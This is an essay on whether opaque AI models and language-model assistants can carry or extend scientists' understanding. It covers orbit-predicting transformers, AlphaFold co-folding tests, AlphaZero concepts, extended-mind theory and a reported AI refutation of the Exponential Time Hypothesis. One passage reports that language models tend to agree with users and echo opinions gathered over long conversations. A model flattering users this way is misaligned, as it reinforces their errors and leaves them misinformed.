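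Žliobaitė thinks that learned instruments differ somewhat from thermometers because they also do some of the inference that scientists used to do, such as deciding which patterns in the data matter. If understanding consists in making inferences, learned instruments are better candidates than thermometers for being part of it. But they would have to make the right kind of inference, and deciding that a pattern matters differs from working out what would happen if it changed.

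Astronomers have already had a similar debate about simulations. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, recall that two decades ago some people dismissed work with simulations as not "real" theory, though the field now accepts it. They suggest that opaque networks may likewise become tools for "pragmatic understanding", the skill of using one's knowledge and tools to achieve scientific aims. The comparison is encouraging, but astronomers who run a simulation usually know which equations it solves, even if they do not follow the steps. Users of opaque networks also have to work without knowing what rule the network applies.

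### Fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks often understand things themselves. On this view, a system understands some property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect the model to the target, and the model supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of all the data and predicts much better than chance. A system that only memorises its data, such as a table with every answer, therefore understands nothing.

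Freeborn thinks this understanding is usually "fractured". The quantities inside a network often don't match the ones scientists use, and its competence comes from many pieces that each work locally rather than from a few principles that work everywhere. The tiny gravity network, for example, has one straight line for distances below 2 and another for distances above 2, and neither contains a squared term.

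Freeborn deliberately keeps these conditions weak and does not claim that meeting them is enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding. The account also treats the network as a subject that understands, not as a vehicle of someone else's understanding. If Freeborn is right, a fractured network can answer one what-if question correctly and the next one wrongly, and its users cannot tell from the answers alone which is which.

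### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's physics. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars, with up to ten planets per system. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 is an exact match).

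Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They also trained it on forces from about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its outputs. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the formulas don't include distance, so they imply that doubling a planet's distance from its star would leave the force unchanged. Under Newton's law, the force would fall to a quarter. A much simpler method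 that had the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the test was possible to pass.

In a small test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the orbits of five planets and ten true forces for each orbit. Their predictions of the remaining forces were mostly poor too, but the models were not told in the instructions that the numbers were forces.

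The orbit network can be used to answer some what-if questions. It can predict where a planet would be if the planet had started somewhere else, since that is just another orbit, but it fails on questions about the force that produces the orbit. Vafa and colleagues compare the network to Kepler, who could predict the planets' positions very well from the shapes of their orbits but could not explain why the orbits had those shapes.

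Two studies published in February 2026 complicate this result. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training destroyed what the test was meant to detect. They repeated the experiment without changing the network's weights, and looked for a weighted sum of its internal values that would give the force. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in the training data, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After further training of the whole network, the correlation between its outputs and the true force was only 0.05. The best formula for the weighted sum was only approximate, but it included a 1/r² term.

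They suggest this happened because the star had the same mass throughout the extra training data, so the network could reduce its errors there by dropping information it needed elsewhere. They also found that extra training can make a network look better than it is. When they tried to read off the energy of the gas from a network that predicted supernova explosions badly, the errors were about 140%. After further training they fell to 18%, but only because the network had learned the answers from the test itself.

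This is good evidence that Vafa and colleagues' method can miss things. But Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that researchers may be able to read a quantity off a network that doesn't use it. Similarly, a detective could work out from the shadows in a photograph what time it was taken, though the camera did nothing with that information. Internò and colleagues also knew they were looking for a force, and someone who had never heard of forces could have used the network for years without finding one.

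In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the network instead of the test. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, so their network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their network exact coordinates and added small errors to the training data so that it would learn to correct its own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions it could use.

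With only two past positions, the network came to represent the force almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. This makes sense, because the next position is roughly

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + aΔt²

where r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions, Δt is the time between them and a is the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. A network that sees only r₁ and r₂ has to work out a. With 100 past positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and carry on round it. That network represented the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with about 0.9.

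The network with 100 positions predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors, but it contained a less accurate account of why planets move as they do.

The difference would matter if someone asked what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit moves at a speed of √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass and r is the planet's distance from the sun. To escape, it would need a speed of √(2GM/r). Halving M lowers the escape speed to the speed the planet already has, so the planet would leave and never return. A network that continues the ellipse would wrongly predict that the planet stays in orbit. The network with two positions would get this wrong too, because the sun's mass never varied in its training data. Even a network that correctly represents the force can be used to answer only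 the what-if questions that its inputs and training allow.

Physicists have also tested larger networks that simulate fluids and other systems. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tests five designs under 25 conditions and concludes that their ability is "highly conditional". More data and larger networks helped in some conditions but did not reliably remove the failures. However, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) warns that a network that generates a video with impossible motion may still have learned the law that the motion breaks.

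### Drugs that stay where nothing holds them

Biologists face the same problem in their daily work. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicts the shape of a single chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, but it can't show that the shape depends on haem, the molecule that holds the iron. Two structural biologists quoted by Buijsman and Durán point out that a real chain would not take this shape without haem.

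Newer programs predict how a protein and a small molecule, such as a drug, fit together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs by changing the place where the molecule binds. One of their proteins was CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They replaced all 11 of the amino acids that hold the ATP in place, in three different ways. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often the ATP would stay bound:

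| Change to the 11 amino acids | ATP bound in the simulation | What the four programs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% of the time | ATP in its usual place |
| Replaced with glycine, which is tiny | 42% | ATP in its usual place |
| Replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Some movement, but two programs left the ATP entirely inside the site |
| Replaced with amino acids of opposite size and character | 0% | ATP still in the site, sometimes overlapping other atoms |

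The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ATP also stayed bound much of the time in the simulation. The last two results are much more damaging, because the programs gave nearly the same answer when the site was full of bulky amino acids as when it was the right shape for ATP.

Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 pairs of proteins and molecules. Among its more confident predictions, 78% placed the molecule correctly in the normal protein, and 42% to 52% still placed it there after the changes. So many predictions did change, but in more than half of the cases AlphaFold 3 had got right, the prediction seems to have stayed the same. One likely reason is that these programs look up related proteins, and a protein with 11 altered amino acids is still related to the same ones.

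The programs failed in different ways. When Masters and colleagues added small chemical groups to glucose to stop it binding to another protein, a program called Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first group. They count this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the altered glucose stayed bound 81% of the time. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually as they added more groups.

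These programs often give wrong answers when a chemist needs to know how a mutation would affect a drug. Their opacity doesn't explain the errors, since nobody can follow all the steps of the physics-based simulation either. The simulation responded to the changes because its rules describe how atoms attract and repel one another. Masters and colleagues had no laboratory results for the altered proteins, so the simulation could be wrong in detail, but it is hard to believe that ATP would stay in a site with no room for it.

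Later work has improved the programs without removing the problem. *Data driven selection of consensus docking pipelines for structure based hit identification* reports that the program Boltz-2 predicts how strongly molecules bind almost as well as physics-based methods and over 1,000 times faster, and that a variant reduces the number of overlapping atoms. But *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that Boltz-2 matched or beat a physics-based method on one protein and did worse than a basic method on another. It tended to do best when the molecules resembled ones in its training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports the same pattern in the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs.

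An experienced chemist may notice that nothing in a predicted structure is holding the ATP in place, and run a simulation to check. She understands the binding better than a colleague who accepts the prediction, although both have the same prediction program. The simulation could be part of her understanding if she uses it to work out which amino acids matter. The prediction program is less plausibly part of it, because its output on this question doesn't vary with what the binding depends on.

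### Taking ideas out of the network

People can also try to extract what a network has learned and then reason with it themselves. Internò and colleagues did this with a network that predicts how a simulated gas changes. They searched for a formula for the gas's energy and found that the energy was about 1.48 times the pressure; the correct figure for this gas is 1.5. A physicist can use such a formula without the network.

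A formula also makes mistakes easier to see. For the supernova network, the same method gave 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2), where P is the pressure. This implies that the energy could never rise above 0.35, however high the pressure, which a physicist would see is absurd. But in both cases the researchers already knew the right answer and which quantity to look for.

In chess, people learned something new from a trained network. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025) describes how researchers searched its network for concepts that human players might not have. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it, which showed that it contained useful information, and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

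The researchers then measured how well four of the world's top grandmasters played before learning the concepts, and gave them a fixed amount of time to study positions that illustrated each one. The grandmasters also saw some of the continuations that AlphaZero had considered, which answer what-if questions by showing what could happen if a player made a certain move. All four did better afterwards.

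Only four people took part, and comparing them with their own earlier results doesn't show how much of their improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice on difficult positions. It also helped that they were grandmasters, since a beginner who saw the same positions would probably have learned very little, just as Maya learned little from being told that the moon causes the tides. But the result suggests that a network can lead people to understand something new even if nobody can follow its calculations.

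In this study the network was a source of the grandmasters' understanding, not a vehicle for it. They learned from AlphaZero without knowing what its weights meant, and they can apply those lessons in tournaments, where the rules forbid them to consult a computer.

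## Whether a language model can be part of a scientist's mind

Most scientists can consult a language model whenever they like, unlike chess grandmasters in a tournament. Clark thinks this continues a very old practice. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems, which combine the brain with non-biological resources, and that we should remember this when we consider the risks and benefits of AI. A defender of embedded cognition could agree, since the brain might still be the only part of a hybrid system that thinks. Whether a language model is part of a scientist's mind depends on how she uses it.

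Suppose Hana, an oceanographer, works with a language-model assistant every day. She is studying a plan to build a barrage, a dam that generates electricity from the tides, across the inner end of a long bay. Water in a bay that is open to the sea at one end sloshes in and out with a natural period of roughly

T = 4L/√(gh)

where L is the bay's length, h is its depth and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the bay is 320 km long and 75 m deep, T is 13.1 hours. High tides arrive about every 12.4 hours. A barrage that cut off the innermost 10 km would reduce T to 12.7 hours, which is closer to the timing of the tides, so the tides would get higher. Physicists call this resonance, and it is also why a child on a swing goes higher when the pushes match the swing. Hana could work all this out alone, but she usually does it with the assistant.

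### How the assistant compares with Otto's notebook

Otto always has his notebook with him and can easily look things up in it. He automatically believes what he reads there, and he accepted each entry when he wrote it down.

Hana's assistant is nearly as constant a presence, since she has it open all day and rarely works without it. But the company that runs it can replace the model behind it at any time, whereas Inga's memory changes but is never replaced overnight. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, recall a complaint from 2020 that GPT-3 could solve x + 4 = 10 but gave 50,000 as the solution to x + 40000 = 100000. They could not reproduce the mistake with a later version of ChatGPT. New versions are usually better, but what users have learned about the old version's weaknesses may no longer be true.

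Many assistants can also store information from earlier sessions. If Hana told hers the depth of the bay last month, and it uses that figure today, this stored information is the part of the assistant most like Otto's notebook. But stored conversations can influence answers that ought to be independent. Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, warns that language models tend to agree with the user, and that the risk may grow as the user's opinions accumulate in a long conversation. If Hana once mentioned that she expected the barrage to lower the tides, the assistant may now be more likely to agree with her. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* quotes Clark as saying that the more closely technology fits a person's "needs, habits, and preferences", the harder it becomes to tell where the person stops. An assistant that fits Hana too well may just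 repeat her opinions back to her. Like Otto's notebook, it can preserve mistakes, but it can also supply new arguments for them.

The assistant is easy to use and replies in seconds, but its answer may depend on how Hana words the question. Marinov cites studies in which small changes in wording altered answers to individual questions even when average performance stayed the same. He also describes a study in which models answering scientific questions failed, in more than 60% of cases, to use facts they had learned in training when the prompt contained other information. These problems make access less dependable, but they don't clearly disqualify the assistant, because people also fail to remember things until someone asks in the right way.

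The requirement of past acceptance is harder to meet, because Hana can't have accepted an answer that did not exist until she asked for it. Clark and Chalmers already doubted this requirement, and *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* proposes replacing it with a scale of transparency. A very efficient electronic phone book could plausibly qualify on that scale, so an assistant might too. But this brings back Rupert's problem about directory assistance in a worse form. If Hana already believes whatever the assistant would tell her, she has beliefs about Finnish grammar and medieval law, which she has never thought about.

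### The trouble with checking

Automatic belief is the most problematic condition for language models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, whereas people should not automatically accept what a language model produces. A language model that someone uses well therefore fails the condition and is, in the paper's words, "consulted, not extended". A user who accepts everything the model produces meets the condition but ends up with more false beliefs.

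Suppose the assistant gives Hana 100 answers in a week and five are wrong. If she accepts all 100, she acquires five false beliefs. If she checks them all, she may catch most of the errors, but then she is assessing the answers as someone else's work.

Marinov recommends that a researcher put a question to several models separately, without revealing her own opinion, then compare the answers and check factual claims against an outside source. She needs the outside source because different models may share the same errors. If three models each got 10% of answers wrong independently, all three would be wrong about the same question once in 1,000 questions. If their errors came from the same training data, all three might be wrong together nearly once in ten. Marinov suggests that this way of working can be related to extended cognition. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, though, the models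 are useful sources for the researcher but not part of her mind.

Better models would make the problem less serious. Margondai and colleagues support their warning with studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right. If Hana's assistant made only one mistake in 10,000 answers, accepting its answers automatically would be reasonable, and the conflict between trust and reliability would mostly disappear.

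Automatic acceptance would help Hana to have extended beliefs, but not necessarily to understand anything. Petra trusts her infallible oracle completely and still doesn't understand Dutch roll, while Barbara, who checks her algebra, does. If understanding doesn't require automatic acceptance, Hana's failure to meet that condition doesn't show that she lacks understanding.

### Trust that the user has learned

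Someone who wants to keep the condition could say that Hana can trust some kinds of answer and check others. Suppose 20 of her 100 answers are references to papers, and 4 of the 5 errors are among them. If she checks only the references, she accepts the other 80 answers automatically, and only one of them is wrong. The error rate among the answers she doesn't check falls from 5% to 1.25%, and she trusts those answers as much as Otto trusts his notebook.

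People do seem to trust selectively. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users, describes people who trust language models with coding, brainstorming or personal advice but not with citations, summaries of articles or basic calculations. The study calls this pattern contradictory, because the tasks people distrust may seem simpler than the ones they trust. It could also be a sensible response to experience. A programmer soon finds out if code doesn't run, and a made-up citation is easy to expose. Trust in personal advice is harder to justify this way, since people seldom learn what would have happened if they had acted differently.

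Vigilance can also operate in the background. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, describe how people keep track of where information came from and are sensitive to a speaker's competence, motives and possible dishonesty. Much of this takes little effort. Suppose the assistant tells Hana that the bay's natural period is 6.6 hours. Even if she hadn't planned to check the answer, she may notice at once that it is wrong, because it matches the formula for a closed lake, 2L/√(gh), and the bay is open to the sea.

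We treat our own memories in the same way. Inga would hesitate if she seemed to remember that the museum was on 530th Street. So it seems better to require that people accept answers by default, rather than accept every answer. This is also compatible with Clark's view that Otto's notebook would stop being part of his mind if he started to double-check it, since people can notice a mistake without looking for one.

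But this vigilance has limits. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that AI systems can combine searching, selecting and summarising in one reply, which gives users fewer chances to judge each step. Hana noticed the mistake about the bay only because she already knew how bays work. Joel would have accepted 6.6 hours as readily as 13.1. If extension requires trust that is both automatic and discriminating, an assistant is more likely to become part of the mind of someone who already understands the subject than of someone who hopes to get that understanding from it.

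### Extension without automatic belief

Margondai and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by instead using a notion of extension that doesn't require automatic belief. Hernández-Orallo and Vold proposed one in *AI Extenders* (2019). They define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled with a person and improves their cognition, and whose removal causes a loss at least as large as that improvement. The loss is larger if the person's own abilities have weakened in the meantime. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

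They write A[E] for a person A whose thinking the extender E has become part of, and A + E for a person and a system working as a pair. They use translation to distinguish extension from other ways of using a machine. Someone who gives a program a whole novel and collects the translation has delegated the job, while someone who studies the result and learns new ways to translate has internalized the skill. In extension, which lies between these, the translator works with the program sentence by sentence, leaves the easy passages to it, translates the hard ones herself, and corrects the output when it makes no sense. If she knows a little of both languages, she and the program can do much better than either could alone.

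In this example, checking is part of what makes the program an extension. This fits Hana's case much better than the conditions drawn from Otto's case do, because she leaves the algebra to the assistant but chooses which effects to include and rejects an answer that can't be right.

The definition needs some adjustment, however. If Hana learns something from the assistant that she can still use without it, she keeps some of the benefit when she closes the program, so strictly the assistant was never an extender. Hernández-Orallo and Vold could say that the assistant extended her only in the tasks she still can't do alone. But then the definition measures dependence, like Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's comparison of scientists with and without a model, and we need the notion of coupling to decide whether the assistant is part of her mind.

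Extension in this sense also doesn't guarantee understanding. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that users need only learn to operate the interface, just as people can drive a car without knowing how it works. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app and doesn't question its directions while things seem to be going well. She gets around the city very well, but would have almost no navigation skills without the app. She and the app may well form one extended navigator. But if someone asked her how closing a bridge would affect the traffic, she could only enter the closure and see which route appeared. *Artificial intelligence and human enhancement* considers the possibility that AI lets people behave as if they had become more intelligent. The driver and Petra both seem to be cases of this.

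### Whether a language model can have a notebook of its own

The usual question is whether ChatGPT can extend its user's mind. Smart and colleagues instead ask whether an outside store of documents can extend a language model, as Otto's notebook extends his mind. They answer no for the system they built.

The system, Digital Andy, answers questions about Clark's philosophy. Smart and colleagues collected 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, and split them into 7,931 paragraphs. A program turned each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that paragraphs with similar meanings had similar lists. When someone types a question, an app turns it into numbers the same way, finds the 20 closest paragraphs, and puts them in a prompt with the question and an instruction to use those paragraphs. A version of GPT-3.5 then writes the answer. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented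 generation.

The model's weights are like Otto's brain, and the store of documents is like his notebook. Without the store, the model's answer to "Who is Otto?" was about the Germanic origins of the name, but when it had the store, it correctly identified him as a character in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment.

Smart and colleagues discuss two reasons to doubt that the store extends the model, one of which they call the redundancy problem. When they told the model to impersonate Clark, it could identify Otto without the store, presumably because its training data included Clark's work. They don't think this matters much. If Inga looked up the museum's address in a notebook, the notebook would serve the same purpose as Otto's, even if she could have remembered the address. Likewise, someone who can multiply 777 by 999 mentally can still do it on paper.

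What matters, they argue, is whether the model uses the retrieved paragraphs, and it seems to. Asked about the "dark room problem", the model without the store failed to connect it with predictive processing, a theory of the brain that Clark defends. With the store, it made the connection. Only when the app retrieved paragraphs could the model answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. (A version that retrieved longer sections missed the passage that mentions her.)

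They answer no because of the other reason, which they call the agency problem. Otto himself decides to open his notebook. But in Digital Andy, the app receives the question, searches the store, writes the prompt and collects the answer, while the model just responds to the text the app sends. It is hard to see why the app should count as part of the model's extended system rather than the model as part of the app's.

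Smart and colleagues' answer is a cautious no. They say that the matter isn't clear-cut, and they note in a footnote that they don't all agree on how important the agency problem is, so the paper gives the view of its lead author, Paul Smart. The problem also may not arise when the model itself decides when to search, as many language models now do. The store it searches could then be part of an extended system centred on the model.

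Hana has no agency problem, because she decides to ask the assistant a question and the answer affects what she does next. Suppose she gets a new assistant that goes through her data every night, picks out interesting results, and has a report ready in the morning. Now the assistant decides when to look things up, and Hana receives text that it has selected for her, much as the model in Digital Andy does. If the agency problem is real, letting a language model decide when to look things up makes it more likely to have an extended mind, but less likely to be part of somebody else's.

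### Assistants that act more like agents

Chalmers seems to have reached a similar conclusion about assistants and their users. According to *Keynote by David Chalmers*, Robophilosophy's report on his 2024 lecture "Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?", he said that as social AI systems become "increasingly agent-like, they will decreasingly extend the mind". Hernández-Orallo and Vold agree that autonomy matters, and hold that a system that is not autonomous can extend a person, whereas an autonomous one can only collaborate.

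However, in 1998 Clark and Chalmers allowed that someone's extended mind could include a spouse or a waiter, both of whom are agents. Hernández-Orallo and Vold similarly think that parents can sometimes extend their young children's cognition. If a parent can do this, autonomy alone can't rule out an AI system.

Whether an agent extends someone's mind may depend on the part it plays in a particular task. The waiter extends the customer's mind by remembering what the customer likes to eat, which a notebook could do too. If the waiter decided that the customer ought to lose weight and brought a salad, that decision would not be part of the customer's mind. Similarly, an AI agent could extend Hana's mind when it carries out a search she specified, but not when it chooses the question and the method itself. Michael Wheeler's *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* distinguishes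 smart machines that normally operate independently from those that work in tight coupling with a user. The same assistant could belong to either group, depending on what Hana asks it to do.

Clark's view of extended minds leaves room for this change. In a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes, he says that the organism remains the core of human thinking and is "currently the most active element". When a language model writes most of an analysis, the person may no longer be the most active element, even if she remains central in that she started the work and will use the result.

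Gutoreva and colleagues propose that AI can safely extend a mind only if the person and the AI regulate each other. They want AI to be a working part of a person's thinking, not merely a tool or a partner. People would keep control of goals, values and the interpretation of results, while AI would look for patterns, combine information and explore what would happen in other circumstances. To prevent people from handing over too much of their thinking, Gutoreva and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to justify their claims, indicate how uncertain they are, and use a variety of sources.

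These suggestions are sensible, but this division of labour is bad for understanding. Exploring what would happen in other circumstances means making what-if inferences. If understanding the bay consists in being able to make such inferences, Hana would be handing over what she needs to practise.

It is also unclear how to tell whether a person and an AI system regulate each other. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how closely they are coupled by mutual information, which is roughly how much we learn about one party's decisions from the other's. Suppose an AI system answers yes to half of a set of questions and no to the rest. If Petra copies every answer, the mutual information is 1 bit per question, the highest possible. If Hana agrees with 90% of its yeses and 90% of its noes, the mutual information is only about 0.53 bits. Someone who always gave the opposite answer would also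 score 1 bit. Gutoreva and colleagues also mention measuring how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. That would distinguish Petra from Hana, although it wouldn't show whether Hana was right to disagree.

### Words that are partly one's own

So far Hana has asked questions and read the answers. She also writes papers with software that suggests how to finish her sentences. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that neither extended cognition nor conversation properly describes this kind of writing. They imagine someone at a conference who says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, then stops mid-sentence because he can't find the word to criticize Deleuze's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it as just what he wanted to say.

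Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this kind of process "midtended", because it is between intending something alone and extending one's thinking into passive materials. It occurs when a system's contributions become part of how someone deliberately creates something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. The contributions have to be small, such as words or strokes of a drawing. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo consider asking ChatGPT a question and getting a complete answer to be closer to conversation. So by their definition, Hana's writing software may be part of a midtended process, but her ordinary exchanges with the assistant are not.

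Suppose Hana types "The barrage would raise the tides because it" and the software suggests "brings the bay closer to resonance". If she was about to write this anyway, the software has only saved her some typing. But Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo recognise that people may also adopt a suggestion because they are lazy or fear their own work is worse than the AI's. Even then, the completed sentence could feel like her own, just as people can feel they understand something when they don't.

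We can test whether she understands the sentence by asking what would happen if the barrage cut off 40 km of the bay instead of 10. By this simple model, T would fall to 11.5 hours, which is further from 12.4 than the original 13.1 was, so the tides would get lower. Someone who had only accepted the suggestion might say that they would rise even more. A reader can't tell from the finished sentence whether its author could have worked out the right answer.

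Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also worry about who controls the suggestions. They imagine smart glasses that suggest a wine to a diner because its producer has paid for the recommendation. The diner may sincerely feel that he wanted that wine. In science, they suggest, a writing assistant might recommend papers from universities that had paid for a marketing package. Barbara's notes can mislead her too, but nobody else can pay to change what she writes in them.

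### Seeing through a tool and seeing into it

People use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on automation, calls them "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". A person sees through a tool when she doesn't notice it, as when she steers a robot by remote control and feels as if there were no machine in between. She sees into a tool when it shows her what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

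*The Over-Extended Mind?* reports that defenders of extended cognition have required people to use an artefact without thinking about how they are using it, as we don't normally think about how our fingers hold a pen. Understanding, however, seems to require tools whose workings we can examine. If Hana can't see how the assistant arrived at 6.6 hours, she may be able to tell that the answer is wrong without knowing which assumption to change.

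Barbara's pen and paper meet both requirements. She doesn't notice the pen, but she can examine every step of her reasoning, because she made the inferences herself and the paper only records them. She might also stop noticing an assistant, but she couldn't examine every step, because much of the inference takes place in a network that she can't follow.

Smooth use is also weaker evidence of extension when the tool is an AI system. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo discuss a smart racket that adjusts a tennis player's movements to improve each shot. The player may feel absorbed in the game and hardly notice the racket. This would suggest that the player was in control if the racket were an ordinary one, but the smart racket may just be good at predicting the player's movements and correcting them unnoticed.

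But extension and understanding conflict less than they seem to. Hana can work quickly, without examining the assistant, while its results make sense, and slow down to examine it when one of them doesn't. If the assistant writes out its formula and numbers, she can check them against what she knows about bays without looking inside the network. The network may have produced the answer quite differently, but whether the written steps are correct matters more for understanding the bay.

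### When an answer is someone else's word

We could also regard the assistant's answers as testimony, which we rely on when we believe something because another person tells us. Marinov summarises an argument by Hauswald (2025) that a language model can't give testimony in the usual sense, because a witness has to believe what she says and communicate it consciously. Hauswald nevertheless thinks a model can play a similar role. We can have good reason to trust it if we have reliable signs that it gives correct answers on the subject.

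Whether or not we call this testimony, it fits badly with the idea that the assistant is part of Hana's mind. When we take someone's word, we rely on a source other than ourselves. Inga isn't taking anyone's word when she remembers the museum's address. Hauswald also compares a user faced with two AI systems that disagree to a novice choosing between two experts, and says the user should look further into how reliable each system is. This is good advice for judging witnesses, but it would be strange to describe Hana as doing this when she makes up her own mind.

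Testimony also passes on knowledge more easily than understanding. If the assistant tells Joel that the barrage would raise the tides, and he has good reason to trust it, he can know that this is true. He still won't understand why, and he may not understand even if the assistant adds that the barrage would bring the bay closer to resonance. Hana might understand at once, like the listener in Grimm's example who needed to hear only the word "traffic". Unlike Maya, who learned about the tides from a single remark by her teacher, Joel can ask the assistant what resonance is, request an example with a swing, and try some questions until he gets them right. If he succeeds, he can still understand the bay without the assistant.

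The case for counting any of this as part of Hana's understanding is strongest when she and the assistant work on a problem together. Suppose she asks it to write out the calculation, sees that it has used the formula for a lake, changes 2L to 4L, and then tries shortening the bay by different amounts. She is now using the lines on her screen as Barbara uses her page. If Barbara's page is part of her grasp of Dutch roll, these lines are part of Hana's grasp of the bay, even though she didn't write all of them. The case for including the network that produced them is weaker, because a colleague could have emailed Hana the same lines, and few people would then say that the colleague's brain was part of her understanding.

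## Results that AI systems reach without the scientist

Hana corrects her assistant's formula and tries out different bays, so some of the reasoning is hers. In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic settled a famous problem in computer science, and Anthropic's system found the main idea without human help. A vehicle of understanding has to be part of someone's reasoning, and no scientist was working through the problem with Anthropic's system when it found the answer. Its work was therefore not part of any scientist's understanding at that time. Some of it may have become part of a scientist's understanding in the following weeks, as people began to work with the proofs.

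### A hypothesis about hard puzzles

Suppose a host is choosing guests from a list of 100 people and has to meet many conditions. Each condition can be met in any of three ways, such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". The problem of deciding whether any guest list meets every condition is called 3-SAT. Trying every list could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the best method known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n people. For 100 people, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps.

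We can write both numbers as 2^(cn), where c measures how much each extra person adds to the work. For trying every list, c is 1, and for the best method in August it was about 0.39. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, claimed that no method could lower c below some fixed number greater than zero, though better methods might bring it down to 0.3 or 0.1. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis concerned the worst case, so many particular puzzles could still be easy.

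In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post from 28 October, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes what OpenAI's method achieves. Leaving out a constant factor, its c is

log log n / √(log n)

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, 0.13 when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. There is therefore no floor, and the hypothesis is false.

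Many researchers had relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. For example, if it were true, no method of finding a given number of people who all know each other would be much better than checking every group of that size. Results like this have now lost their support, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

### What the AI systems did

OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and credited it to one of its models. Anthropic then released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input". The model produced 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to fill roughly a hundred long novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the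 presentation.

People had contributed a good deal before 16 October. Impagliazzo and Paturi had posed the problem, and Anthropic's paper lists 92 references to earlier work. The same is true when a mathematician solves a famous problem alone, and we still credit the solution to the mathematician rather than to their teachers.

Anthropic posted the paper on Hexagon, an online archive, where it has the label "Human understanding: some parts". The label is unusual for a paper announcing a major discovery, because readers normally assume that authors understand their own proof.

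### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a computer language for writing theorems and proofs in complete detail. A program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

Lean would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so people can believe the result without relying on Claude's track record. Lean's check gives them a better reason for belief than Petra has for believing her oracle, which she trusts because it has always been right before.

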